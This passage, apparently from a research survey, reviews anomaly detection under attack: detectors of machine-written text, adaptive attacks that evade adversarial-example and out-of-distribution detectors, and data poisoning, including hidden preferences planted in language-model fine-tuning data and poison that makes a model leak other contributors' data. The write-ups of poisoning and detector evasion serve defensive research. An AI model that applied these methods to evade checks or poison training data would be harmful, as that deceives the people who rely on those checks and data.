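Here $S$ is the cosine similarity, $\bar S^{+}$ is the average similarity of $q$ to examples of its own class, $Z^-$ contains examples of the other class, and $\tau$ is a constant. The term is small when $q$ is much more similar to its own class than to the other.

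Every version therefore uses human texts in training, even though the argument for the method rests on the claim that nobody can sample them adequately. The HRN and energy versions also start from the weights of DeTeCtive, an earlier detector trained on both human and machine-written text.

### Results, and what counts as positive

On DeepFake, with the same language models and subject areas in training and testing, the Deep SVDD version reached an AUROC of 0.983 and an FPR95 of 8.9%, the lowest FPR95 among nine encoders. The highest was 45.3%, from a large BERT model. On RAID-Text, the Deep SVDD version trained only on unedited texts had an AUROC of 0.947 and an FPR95 of 38.3%.

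The meaning of an FPR95 of 38.3% depends on which class is positive, and the paper is inconsistent about this. One passage calls machine text the positive class, while another counts a machine text mistaken for human as a false positive. The average precision figures help resolve this. Only 2.9% of the texts in RAID-Text are human, so guessing gives an average precision of about 3% if human text is positive and 97% if machine text is. The Deep SVDD version scored 73.0% and the energy version 99.7%, although their AUROCs were nearly equal. A detector with an AUROC of 0.947 could not score 73.0% where guessing scores 97%, so human text must be the positive class in the Deep SVDD figure. Machine text is almost certainly the positive class in the energy figure.

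If FPR95 follows the same conventions, the Deep SVDD version accepts 38.3% of machine texts at the threshold that accepts 95% of human ones, which is a TPR of about 62% at an FPR of 5%. The energy version's FPR95 of 28.3% would be the share of human texts it wrongly flags when it catches 95% of machine texts. The two numbers would then not be comparable, which would weaken the paper's advice to prefer the energy version where attacks are likely. The energy version's AUROC on RAID-Text is slightly lower, at 0.936.

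The paper's prose and results table also give different figures for several comparison detectors. Binoculars, which judges a text by how predictable it is to language models, has an AUROC on DeepFake of 0.881 in the prose and 0.617 in the table. The table is the safer guide because it covers every method and measure. In the table, Binoculars has an FPR95 of 40.4% on RAID-Text, and its average precision of 7.3% shows that human text is the positive class there too. At this threshold, the Deep SVDD version is barely better than Binoculars, which needs no training, despite a much higher AUROC (0.947 against 0.824).

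### Which side to model

Zeng and colleagues compared the Deep SVDD version with a standard two-class classifier. Its AUROC was higher on DeepFake (0.983 against 0.890), on RAID-Text (0.947 against 0.845) and on M4, a benchmark in several languages (0.964 against 0.846). They then removed parts of the training on DeepFake:

| Training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Deep SVDD on machine text, with the contrastive term | 0.983 |
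| Deep SVDD on machine text alone | 0.937 |
| Contrastive term alone | 0.886 |
| Deep SVDD on human text alone | 0.696 |

The second row is the best evidence for the argument, because this detector beat the two-class classifier without any human examples. In the last row, the same method did badly when fitted to human text. This resembles the result for images, where a density model fitted only to photographs did little better than guessing.

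However, a single hypersphere is a poor model of something as varied as human writing. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) models human texts because they are plentiful and easier to obtain. It allows for several groups of human texts, each with its own mean and covariance matrix, and scores a new text by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest group. One of its estimators uses only the most tightly clustered part of each group, which limits how much a minority of machine-written texts in the human collection can distort the estimates. This precaution is useful now that machine text is common on the web. A detector of this kind might well beat 0.696, so the experiment on DeepFake doesn't rule out modelling human writing.

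Modelling machine text also has a drawback. *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025) points out that machine text is the class whose distribution changes quickly, and that detectors often do much worse on text from newer models than on text from the models they were trained on.

### Machine text of an unfamiliar kind

If human writing is the sink class, a detector should cope well with new kinds of human writing but let new kinds of machine text pass. Zeng and colleagues tested both by withholding either some subject areas or some language models from the DeepFake training data. These are the AUROCs:

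| Detector | New subject areas | New language models |
|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD version | 0.979 | 0.934 |
| HRN version | 0.980 | 0.952 |
| Energy version | 0.960 | 0.902 |
| DeTeCtive | 0.765 | 0.843 |

All three versions did worse on new language models than on new subject areas, and the Deep SVDD version's FPR95 rose from 10.2% to 25.8%. DeTeCtive, which also learns what human text looks like, had more trouble with new subject areas. This pattern supports Zeng and colleagues' account of what is wrong with earlier detectors, but it also shows a drawback of their own method. All three versions still beat DeTeCtive on new language models.

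A newer model may write much like older ones. After training on RAID-Text, which contains no GPT-4o output, the Deep SVDD version separated GPT-4o's news texts from human ones perfectly. Changing a familiar model's settings, however, can make its text unfamiliar. Dugan and colleagues tested 12 existing detectors at thresholds meant to flag 5% of human texts. A repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse words, cut the share of machine texts caught by up to 38 percentage points. On news articles, Binoculars caught every GPT-4 text written by always choosing the most probable next word, but only 0.1% of texts from Mistral, a smaller open model, when it sampled words at random with the penalty on.

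The detector Binoculars caught 99.6% of ChatGPT's texts but only 45.2% of those from MPT, an open model. Perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, suggests why. Measured with LLaMA 7B, it averaged 3.4 for ChatGPT's texts, 9.1 for human texts and 14.0 for MPT's. A detector that looks for predictable text labels everything else as human, and much of MPT's output is not predictable enough to be flagged.

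Image classifiers with "real" as their sink class failed in the same way, which is why later methods drew their boundary around photographs. The case for accepting unfamiliar text as human is stronger, because a false alarm can lead to an accusation of cheating. But doing so also helps an adversary, whose text can get past Zeng and colleagues' detector by leaving the machine cluster in any direction, even if it resembles nothing a person would write. A detector that modeled human writing would at least require the adversary to imitate human writing.

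### Fixed edits and chosen edits

RAID-Text includes 11 kinds of edit, such as paraphrasing or replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. Dugan and colleagues assume an adversary who has one attempt and knows nothing about the detector, so they test every detector on the same edits. The table gives the percentage of machine-written texts that four of the detectors caught, again at an FPR of 5%. The last detector is a RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2 text.

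| Detector | No edit | Paraphrase | Synonyms | Lookalike letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 85.0 | 96.7 | 96.5 | 9.3 |
| Binoculars | 79.6 | 80.3 | 43.5 | 37.7 |
| GPTZero | 66.5 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 66.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.7 | 72.9 | 79.4 | 21.3 |

Originality, a commercial detector, caught 73% of machine texts on average across the six edits for which Dugan and colleagues give detailed results. It would catch only 9% if an adversary tried all six and kept the most effective. Some edits made machine text easier to detect, and the AUROC of 0.947 that Zeng and colleagues report on RAID-Text is also an average over edits that may include some of this kind.

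An adaptive attacker can also go beyond the listed attacks. Checking for unusual characters would stop the lookalike letters, but an attacker could then search for word changes that move a text away from the machine cluster, or train a language model to write texts that pass. Dugan and colleagues warn that adversaries may probe a detector with repeated queries. They also expect developers to tune their detectors to the benchmark, after which good results on it will be weaker evidence of how well a detector handles other attacks.

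### False accusations within groups of students

Treating human writing as the outlier protects people who write unusually, but not people whose writing resembles a machine's. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) found that human-written biomedical texts full of specialised terms resembled machine text on its measure, which tracks how the predictability of words varies along a text. The paper therefore predicts more false positives on technical writing.

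*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* argues that no detector can avoid such errors if it sees only a single text. It applies the total variation bound to each group of students separately. If $P_G$ is the distribution of texts that students in group $G$ write and $Q$ is the distribution of AI-generated texts, then

$$\mathrm{FPR}_G\ge\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{TV}(P_G,Q)$$

Suppose a group makes up 5% of students, and its writing has a total variation distance of 0.6 from AI text, so the two are far from identical. A detector that catches 80% of AI texts must wrongly flag at least 20% of that group's own work. If it never flags other students' own work, its average false positive rate can be as low as 1%, and a university that checked only the average would miss the problem.

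The paper derives two more bounds from the distance between AI text and each student's writing. In its main example, 10% of students write within a TV of 0.05 of AI text. A detector with a TPR of 80% then has an average FPR of at least $0.10\times(0.80-0.05)=7.5\%$, or at least 750 false accusations if 10,000 students each submit one text they wrote themselves. Keeping the average FPR at 1% would limit the TPR to 15%. If the university requires an FPR of at most 1% for every student, and the closest student is at a TV of 0.05, the detector can catch no more than 6% of AI texts.

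The paper calls these distances illustrative, since nobody has measured them. To support them, it cites a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, in which seven detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of English-test essays by non-native speakers. That shows a serious fault in those detectors, but a different detector might have told the essays from AI text. The paper also describes individual distances below 0.1 as plausible because estimates for human writing as a whole were only 0.2 to 0.4. That does not follow, because one student's writing varies less than a whole population's and so can be much farther from AI text than the pooled writing is. The bound for groups avoids this problem because it uses only pooled writing.

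All three bounds assume that the assessor has one text and knows nothing else about how the student writes. They don't apply if the university also looks at drafts or earlier work, or questions the student in person. They also treat each text as written entirely by a person or entirely by an AI system, which leaves out students who use AI only for ideas or structure.

Measuring the distance for a real group is difficult. A classifier that tells the group's texts from AI texts with accuracy $a$, on equal numbers of each, shows only that TV is at least $2a-1$. The bound on false positives needs an upper limit on TV, which a weak classifier cannot provide. The paper therefore proposes that universities measure false positives directly before using a detector:

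1. Collect texts known to be human-written, sorted by features such as first language, degree programme, year of study and type of assignment.
2. Run the detector on each group and record its FPR.
3. Report each FPR next to the TPR on AI texts written for the same type of assignment.
4. Repeat this for every type of assignment, because a set summary leaves less room for individual style than a personal reflection.
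5. Set thresholds separately for each combination of group and assignment, and do not use the detector where it fails.

Even if the detector flags none of a group's essays, such an audit needs about 300 of them to show with 95% confidence that the FPR is below 1%. With 30 combinations of group and assignment, that comes to 9,000 essays, all of which must be reliably human-written. With separate thresholds, the detector may also miss more AI-written work from the group at a TV of 0.6 than from others, because holding that group's FPR to 1% limits its TPR to 61%.

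## Detecting inputs altered to fool a classifier

Instead of generating a whole image or essay, an adversary can slightly change a genuine input so that a classifier mislabels it. For a classifier $C$ that labels a natural input $x$ as $l$, Carlini and Wagner call another input $x'$ an adversarial example if it is close to $x$ but $C(x')\neq l$. In the targeted version, which they study, the adversary also picks the wrong label in advance.

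Two measures of closeness are common. The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes to all pixel values. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. An L∞ limit of 8/255, a standard choice for small images, lets the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Researchers turned to detection because attempts to classify altered images correctly had failed. Detection looks easier because it doesn't require recovering the right label. Researchers also had reason to expect the alteration to leave a statistical trace, since the attacker computes it from the classifier's internals and nothing makes it resemble the noise or blur in real photographs. An altered image might therefore have odd pixel statistics, cause unusual activity inside the network, or lose its wrong label when someone adds a little noise.

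### Ten detectors and a joint attack

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner tested this idea on ten detectors from seven papers, using the MNIST collection of handwritten digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs. Three trained a neural network to recognise altered images. Three used principal component analysis (PCA), which describes data by the directions in which they vary most. Two compared the distributions of natural and altered images, and two checked whether a label stays the same after blurring the image or randomly changing the network.

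An attacker unaware of the detector looks for a nearby image with the wrong label. To defeat the detector too, the attacker adds a second penalty and minimises

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2+c\,\bigl(\ell_{\text{classifier}}(x')+\ell_{\text{detector}}(x')\bigr)$$

The first penalty falls as the target label's score rises relative to the others, and the second falls as the anomaly score drops towards the threshold. The constant $c$ sets the weight of the penalties relative to the size of the change. Gradient descent then repeatedly adjusts all the pixels together to lower the total. The form varied between detectors, but every version optimised against the classifier and the detector at the same time.

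The table gives the results. "Distortion" is the average L2 distance between original and altered images, compared with an attack on the unprotected network.

| What the detector uses | Attack unaware of the detector | Attack aimed at the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Extra output class | Caught 98.5% (MNIST) | Always succeeded, distortion up 10% |
| Second network, given the image | 98% accurate (MNIST) | Always succeeded, distortion up 13% |
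| Second network, given inner layers | TPR 81% at FPR 28% (CIFAR-10) | Succeeded, distortion up 34% |
| PCA of the image | Worked on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded |
| PCA before classification | Not tested | Easier than an ordinary convolutional network |
| PCA of inner layers | TPR 62% at FPR 37% (MNIST) | Not needed |
| MMD between batches | Missed batches of 100 (MNIST) and 10,000 (CIFAR-10) | Not needed |
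| Density of inner-layer outputs | Worked on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded, distortion up 86% (MNIST) |
| Random changes to the network | Caught 75% (MNIST) and 95% (CIFAR-10) | 98% success, distortion up 80% (MNIST) and fivefold (CIFAR-10) |
| Blurring | Undid 80% of attacks (MNIST) | Succeeded, no extra distortion |

Some of the traces that detectors relied on were specific to one dataset. PCA separated natural from altered digits because MNIST images have an almost entirely black border, which the attack had slightly brightened. An attacker can leave the border unchanged, and CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border. On CIFAR-10, the density detector rated the altered image as more typical than its original 80% of the time.

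A neural network distinguished digits altered by an attack from natural ones with 98% accuracy, so the two distributions must differ greatly. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test missed this difference for the same attack. Carlini and Wagner go too far in taking its failure as a sign that statistical tests will not detect adversarial examples without significant modification.

The strongest detector switched off random parts of the network and measured how much the predictions varied. It still caught 60% of the images altered by a first joint attack, because the variation score changed by orders of magnitude during the search and no value of $c$ balanced the terms. A second attack targeted many random versions of the network at once and succeeded in 98% of attempts. The changes to CIFAR-10 photographs had to be five times larger but were still invisible.

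Keeping a detector's parameters secret helped little. An attacker who trained a surrogate for the extra-class detector on different images of digits fooled the real one 98% of the time. The same approach fooled the detector that uses inner layers 84% of the time, or 98% with 28% more distortion. Separately trained detectors of the same design evidently accept many of the same altered images.

### A noise test and 25 rounds of retraining

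Two years later, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann proposed a detector that adds random noise to an image and measures how the classifier's logits change. In ordinary adversarial examples, the noise partly undoes the effect of the alteration, and the logits move back towards the true class. They reported that the detector caught 99% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 while wrongly flagging 1% of unaltered images.

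Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, first strengthened this detector by training a small neural network on each image's logits and the average logits of its noisy copies. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught at least 99% of images from a standard attack. They then computed the average logits of genuine images in each class, with and without noise, and altered images until their logits matched both averages for the target class. At the same false positive rate, neither the original test nor the stronger version caught more than 2.2% of these images.

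The obvious response is to train the detector on images made with the new attack. The table shows the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 5% for a detector trained once on these images and for one retrained repeatedly.

| Training of the detector | Earlier, logit-matching attack | New attack aimed at this detector |
|---|---|---|
| Once, on the logit-matching attack | 62.7% | 1.7% |
| 25 rounds against new attacks | 83.1% | 2.9% |

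In each round, Hosseini and colleagues attacked the current detector and then trained it on 1,000 of the resulting images and 1,000 natural ones. Retraining made the detector better at catching the earlier attack but hardly better at catching one aimed at the retrained version. Both figures in the last column are below 5%, so the detector flagged altered images less often than genuine ones.

The paper concludes that logit statistics cannot reveal adversarial examples, but its evidence covers only one small detector attached to one fixed classifier, so it does not establish this for every design. Retraining may have failed because the detector saw only 20 numbers per image, ten logits with noise and ten without, and the attacker had considerable control over all of them. If an attacker can give an altered image the same logits as a genuine one, no detector that sees only logits can tell them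 apart, however long it trains.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a more general reason to doubt strong claims about detection. Suppose a detector, combined with its classifier, is robust on an image $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$. This means that it accepts $x$ and labels it correctly, and that it either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within $\varepsilon$. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that never rejects anything. Given an image $\hat x$, which may have been altered, the classifier proceeds as follows:

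1. Run the detector on $\hat x$. If it accepts the image, output its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts.
3. Output the detector's label for that image, or guess if there is none.

This classifier is correct whenever $\hat x$ lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$. If the detector accepts $\hat x$ in the first step, its label must be right, because $\hat x$ is also within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. If it rejects $\hat x$, the search cannot come up empty, because the original $x$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other image $x'$ first, but by the triangle inequality

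$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le\frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon$$

so the detector's label for $x'$ must be right as well. Error-correcting codes work in a similar way, since a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

Conversely, a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ yields a detector robust at $\varepsilon$. The detector rejects an image if any other image within $\varepsilon/2$ gets a different label. If we ignore computing time, the option to reject inputs therefore only doubles the size of the changes a system can withstand.

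Tramèr used the first construction to check the published claims for 14 detectors. For 12 of them, the claims implied a classifier far more robust than any known. One CIFAR-10 detector reportedly handled 75% of images correctly under L2 changes of up to 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy under changes of up to 1.45, while the best existing one reached 30%. Another detector reportedly worked well on MNIST for changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. At that distance, an attacker could often replace one digit with another. Most of the 14 detectors had not been tested against adaptive attacks, and later work broke several of them.

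With neural networks, the construction's second step is usually impractical because nobody knows an efficient way to search every image within a given distance. A fast, robust detector could therefore exist even if no fast classifier is equally robust. Tramèr considers this unlikely to explain the published claims. The constructed classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and a shortage of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing time. On CIFAR-10, for example, classifiers can learn to resist attacks on every training image and still fail on many new ones.

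This is evidence about current methods, and the proof does not settle the question. In the backdoor game of Christiano and colleagues, limits on computing time alone determined whether detection was possible. The reduction is best used as a plausibility check. If a detector implies a record-breaking classifier, either it is an unnoticed breakthrough or, more probably, it has not yet been tested against a good enough attack. The check requires a distance between the original and the altered input, so it does not cover images generated from scratch.

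### Making outsiders look familiar

An attacker can use the same small changes against an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, to make an outside image look familiar or a genuine one look foreign. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022), Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues attacked the anomaly scores of existing detectors directly, with an L∞ limit of 8/255. Developers had claimed that some of these detectors were robust, but had tested them only with tiny changes or with attacks on the classifier instead of the anomaly score. One such detector, OSAD, had an AUROC of 0.813 when the attack targeted its classifier and 0.544 when it targeted the score.

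The table shows AUROCs averaged over eight outside datasets, with CIFAR-10 as the genuine data. Adversarial training trains a network on altered inputs so that it learns to handle them correctly.

| Detector | No attack | Outside images altered | Both kinds altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, large vision network | 0.995 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| OpenGAN, trained with generated outliers | 0.971 | 0.425 | 0.266 |
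| Best earlier adversarially trained classifier | 0.821 | 0.648 | 0.415 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

The detector that performed best on unaltered images performed worst under attack, scoring almost every outside image as more normal than every genuine one.

ATD is the remedy that Azizmalayeri and colleagues propose. It combines adversarial training with outliers that a generator produces. A fixed, adversarially trained network $f$ turns images into features. A generator $G$ produces artificial features from random noise $z$, and a discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that features come from a genuine image. The discriminator tries to maximise, and the generator to minimise,

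$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{genuine}}\log\min_{x^*}D(f(x^*))+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outside}}\log\Bigl(1-\max_{x^*}D(f(x^*))\Bigr)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_z\log\bigl(1-D(G(z))\bigr)$$

Here $x^*$ ranges over altered versions of each image within the limit. The first two terms train the discriminator on the most damaging changes to CIFAR-10 photographs and to real outside images (pictures of food). The generated features need no further alteration, because the generator is already trained to fool the discriminator.

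Most of the robustness came from the feature network. Replacing it with an ordinary network lowered the AUROC when both kinds of image were attacked from 0.693 to 0.029. Removing adversarial training of the discriminator lowered it only to 0.511. When the genuine data was CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, ATD reached 0.553, a little better than guessing.

ATD's average for CIFAR-10 was also raised by easy outsiders such as handwritten digits. Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, retested ATD with only CIFAR-100 images as outsiders and measured an AUROC of 0.371 under attack. Their detector, AROS, reached 0.801 under the same attack and 0.764 under the strongest one they tried. AROS trains on artificial embeddings from sparsely populated regions around the genuine classes. A further layer moves each embedding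 towards one of two stable points, one for genuine images and one for outsiders, so that a small displacement should fade.

On ImageNet, AROS had AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.75 under attack, with a smaller perturbation limit of 4/255. Its protection weakens detection on unaltered images. Over 15 pairs of datasets, AROS averaged 0.820 on unaltered images, while the best unprotected detector averaged 0.934 on unaltered images and 0.016 under attack. The tests used standard attacks adapted to detection scores, and an attack built around the new layer might lower AROS's scores further.

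### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent detectors withstand attacks better than those of 2017, but none comes close to its normal performance once the attacker targets it. The size of the improvement also depends on how the attack was set up. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) improved on ATD's AUROC by 7 points with CIFAR-10 as the genuine data and by 10 points with CIFAR-100, without needing a large set of outliers. Those gains are averages over five attacks and a test with no attack, whereas a real attacker would use whichever attack works best. *TriScore* had the best AUROC in 27 of 40 combinations of attack and network, but those attacks targeted only the classifier, not the detector.

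Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) also use noise in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*. Their detector scores 25 noisy copies of an image, takes the median, and adds a bonus if the scores hardly vary. When images from outside the training distribution were altered by up to 8/255, a detector based on the highest softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.04 on CIFAR-10. The best version of the new detector reached 0.59 on CIFAR-10 and 0.45 on CIFAR-100. These figures may be too high, because the attack followed the gradient of the underlying score and did not account for the median or the bonus. Hosseini and colleagues defeated the earlier noise test by including the effect of noise in their attack.

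Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, test whether an image keeps its label after six mild changes, such as a slight rotation or JPEG compression. This check distinguished ordinary images from ones altered by up to 2/255 with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for the highest softmax probability. An attacker who also penalised unstable labels could evade the check but then fooled the classifier far less often. Similarly, in the 2017 result for random changes to the network, evasion was possible but required larger changes to the input. Kalita and Singh did not test stronger adaptive attacks, which might evade the check while still fooling the classifier more often.

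Retraining against adaptive attacks has also worked better than it did in 2019. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, start with a copy of the classifier and train it to recover the true label of images altered to fool both networks. This second network, the verifier, then checks the first one's predictions. If the classifier predicts $\hat y$, the anomaly score is

$$A(x)=1-\pi(\hat y\mid x)$$

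where $\pi$ is the probability that the verifier gives to that label. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, the TPR was 39% at an FPR of 5%, far above the 2.9% that Hosseini and colleagues got from their retrained detector. Unlike that detector, the verifier sees the whole image and learns to classify it. Even so, about 57% of the altered images that fooled the classifier also got past the verifier.

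An attack with an L2 limit of 3.0, a type of change the verifier wasn't trained on, got past it about 96% of the time. Part of that increase may come from allowing larger changes, since changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of only about 1.7. STL-10 images have nine times as many pixels, so the same change gives about 5.2. The L2 limit is therefore stricter than the 8/255 limit on STL-10, where only 38% of attacks got through.

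Tramèr's check gives no reason to doubt these results. A detector that stops about 43% of attacks at 8/255 implies a slow classifier that is right on roughly 43% of images at 4/255, and adversarially trained classifiers had already reached 79% by 2022. The reverse construction would turn one of those classifiers into a slow detector that withstands attacks of up to 8/255 on 79% of images, although the detector might also reject or mislabel up to 21% of unaltered ones.

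## Filtering poisoned examples out of training data

The attacks on classifiers described so far change an input after training. In data poisoning, the adversary instead plants examples in the training data. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of attack. Indiscriminate attacks raise the error rate on ordinary inputs, targeted attacks cause mistakes on inputs chosen in advance, and backdoor attacks make the model misbehave whenever an input contains a trigger. Planting the examples can be as easy as opening a user account. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) identifies public discussion pages as a practical route into the web text that developers collect for language models.

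The usual defence is data sanitisation, which applies anomaly detection to the training set. The defender fits a detector to all the examples, scores each one, discards those with the highest scores and trains the model on the rest. The filtering happens before training, whereas the backdoor defences discussed earlier look for triggers at evaluation time.

Data sanitisation relies on the assumption that poison resembling clean data has little effect on the model. If this is true, an adversary can pass the filter or change the model, but not both. Filtering is also harder because the detector learns what is normal from data that already contain the poison.

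### Clusters of poisoned points

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested this assumption on simple linear classifiers with five detectors:

| Detector | What makes an example suspicious |
|---|---|
| L2 | It is far from the average of its class |
| Slab | It is far from that average along the line between the two class averages |
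| Loss | A model trained on the unfiltered data fits it badly |
| SVD | Much of it lies outside the main directions in which the data extend |
| k-NN | It is far from its fifth-nearest neighbour |

The adversary knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, but could add poisoned examples equal to at most 3% of the clean data. The defender discarded 5% of each class, so the filter removed more examples than the adversary had added. Earlier attacks, which were not designed to get through a filter, did not evade these detectors.

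Koh and colleagues got past the detectors in two ways. One was to place the poisoned points close together, which helps against the last three detectors in the table. Six identical points each have five neighbours at distance zero, so the k-NN detector treats them as normal even if they are far from all the clean data. The loss detector's model is also more likely to fit a tight group, and such a group can pull the SVD detector's main directions towards itself.

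Koh and colleagues prove that, for common two-class linear models, clustering the poisoned points does not weaken the attack, even though the adversary gives up the freedom to spread them out. If the acceptance region for each class is convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its members, the adversary can match the effect of any set of poisoned points by placing the same number of points at only two locations, one per class. The proof treats the acceptance region as fixed and allows fractional copies of a point. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the adversary could prevent that by adding small random differences to the copies.

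The L2 and slab detectors are harder to influence because they depend on class averages. If the poison adds 3% to a class and every poisoned point must lie within a distance $\tau$ of the average, it can move that average by at most 3% of $\tau$. The acceptance region therefore stays almost where it was, and the adversary can treat it as a constraint:

$$\max_{D_p}\;L_{\text{test}}(\hat\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_p\subseteq A,\quad |D_p|=0.03\,|D_c|$$

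Here $D_c$ is the clean data, $D_p$ is the poison, and $A$ is the acceptance region. $L_{\text{test}}(\hat\theta)$ is the test loss of the model trained on both $D_c$ and $D_p$. The adversary looks for the most damaging poison that the filter accepts.

Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%, even with the detectors in place. For the spam filter, 3% was about 124 emails. A person might still have noticed the poisoned examples, because they were word counts that need not correspond to any grammatical text.

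### Poison aimed at one image

A targeted attack needs to change only one prediction, so its poison can stay closer to the clean data than that of an indiscriminate attack, which has to change how a model treats many inputs. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) altered a small share of training photographs almost imperceptibly and left their labels correct. They chose alterations that would push a network trained on the photographs towards the wrong label for one particular test image. On ImageNet, altering 0.05% of the training images by at most 8/255 per colour value made newly trained networks mislabel the chosen image 80% of the time.

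Filtering hardly helped on CIFAR-10, where removing the most unusual 10% of the training data caught 248 poisoned images, compared with the 200 expected from removing 10% at random. That implies about 2,000 poisoned images in total, so the filter removed 12.4% of the poisoned images and 9.9% of the clean ones. More than 1,700 poisoned images remained. In another of the paper's experiments, 500 were enough for the attack to succeed 90% of the time, so a model trained on the filtered dataset would probably still have been compromised.

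Geiping and colleagues also tried differentially private training, which adds noise to limit how much any single example can influence the model. This weakened the attack, but reducing its success rate below 15% lowered accuracy on ordinary images by more than 20 percentage points.

### Ordinary answers that carry a preference

Adversaries can also use language models to hide poison. Developers often fine-tune language models on pairs of requests and answers, and another model may have written the answers. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed such a "teacher" model to favour one subject: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The teacher then gave short answers to everyday requests, and the researchers deleted every answer in which they detected a trace of the subject using a keyword list or a language model. One of the remaining examples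 simply converts 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit.

Other models trained on these answers still acquired the preference, even when the teacher came from a different developer. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of 50 "Name your favourite ..." questions that the trained model answers with the chosen subject. It was close to zero after training on clean answers.

Draganov and colleagues tested two kinds of defender. The basic defender expects poisoning but knows neither the method nor the subject. The oracle defender knows both, as well as which model wrote the data. The six main defences include random removal as a control. The table shows the share flagged as a range across the four subjects, and the ASR as an average across those subjects and two trained models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini.

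| Defence | Poisoned examples flagged | ASR afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Removing 10% at random | 10% by design | 58% |
| Word frequencies, basic | 4.1–5.1% | 59% |
| Word frequencies, oracle | 4.3–5.4% | 60% |
| Language model as judge, basic | 0.1–1.2% | 57% |
| Language model as judge, oracle | 1.4–5.8% | 51% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | None (it rewrites them) | 36% |

The same kinds of filter work when the poison has visible content. The basic versions of both filters caught every poisoned example in an older dataset that used an odd word as a trigger. The word-frequency filter flagged about as many examples in the new poison as in clean data, where its false positive rate was 3.6%.

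The oracle judge's low detection rate is not very surprising, because the researchers had already used the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, to delete suspicious answers while preparing the poison. The paraphrasing result is more informative. The average drop from 58% to 36% is substantial, though Draganov and colleagues call it marginal. But the preference partly survived rewriting, so it cannot depend entirely on the exact wording.

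They also tried five more defences on GPT-4.1 Mini. Four looked for unusual examples in an embedding space and left the ASR between 30% and 82%. The fifth was a classifier trained on actual poison for all four subjects, which no real defender would have. It stopped the attack for Stalin but left the ASR at 34% to 56% for the other three. The classifier was only about 30% accurate on five classes, compared with 20% for guessing. That is too weak to judge single examples, but testing thousands of them together might well reveal that a dataset was not clean.

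A test of the whole dataset would also suit this threat better. Every example in most of these datasets was poisoned, so removing 6% of them leaves a dataset that is still entirely poisoned. In a separate experiment, the strength of the attack depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number. The attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 as with 4,000 among 10,000. It is therefore a realistic threat from someone who supplies a large part of a training set, but much less so from one contributor among thousands.

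### A few examples among thousands

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, study an adversary with a small share of the data. A company collects mathematics questions and answers from many contributors and fine-tunes a model on them. The adversary, one of the contributors, submits examples that make the model more likely to reveal the others' questions. Without poison, one of the models reproduced 2.4% of the other contributors' questions almost word for word. Adding 50 poisoned examples to about 5,000 benign ones raised this to 8.8%.

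To see whether a filter could find such poison, Furukawa and Oprea tested three text anomaly detectors on a mix of 100 poisoned and 5,040 benign examples. They ran each detector on the instructions, on the responses and on both together, and set it to flag 2% of the examples. Five of the nine combinations found no poison. The best, CVDD applied to responses, caught 39% of the poison, and 37% of its flags were correct. A language model asked to judge the quality of each example caught only 4% of the poison, no better than flagging the same number of examples at random.

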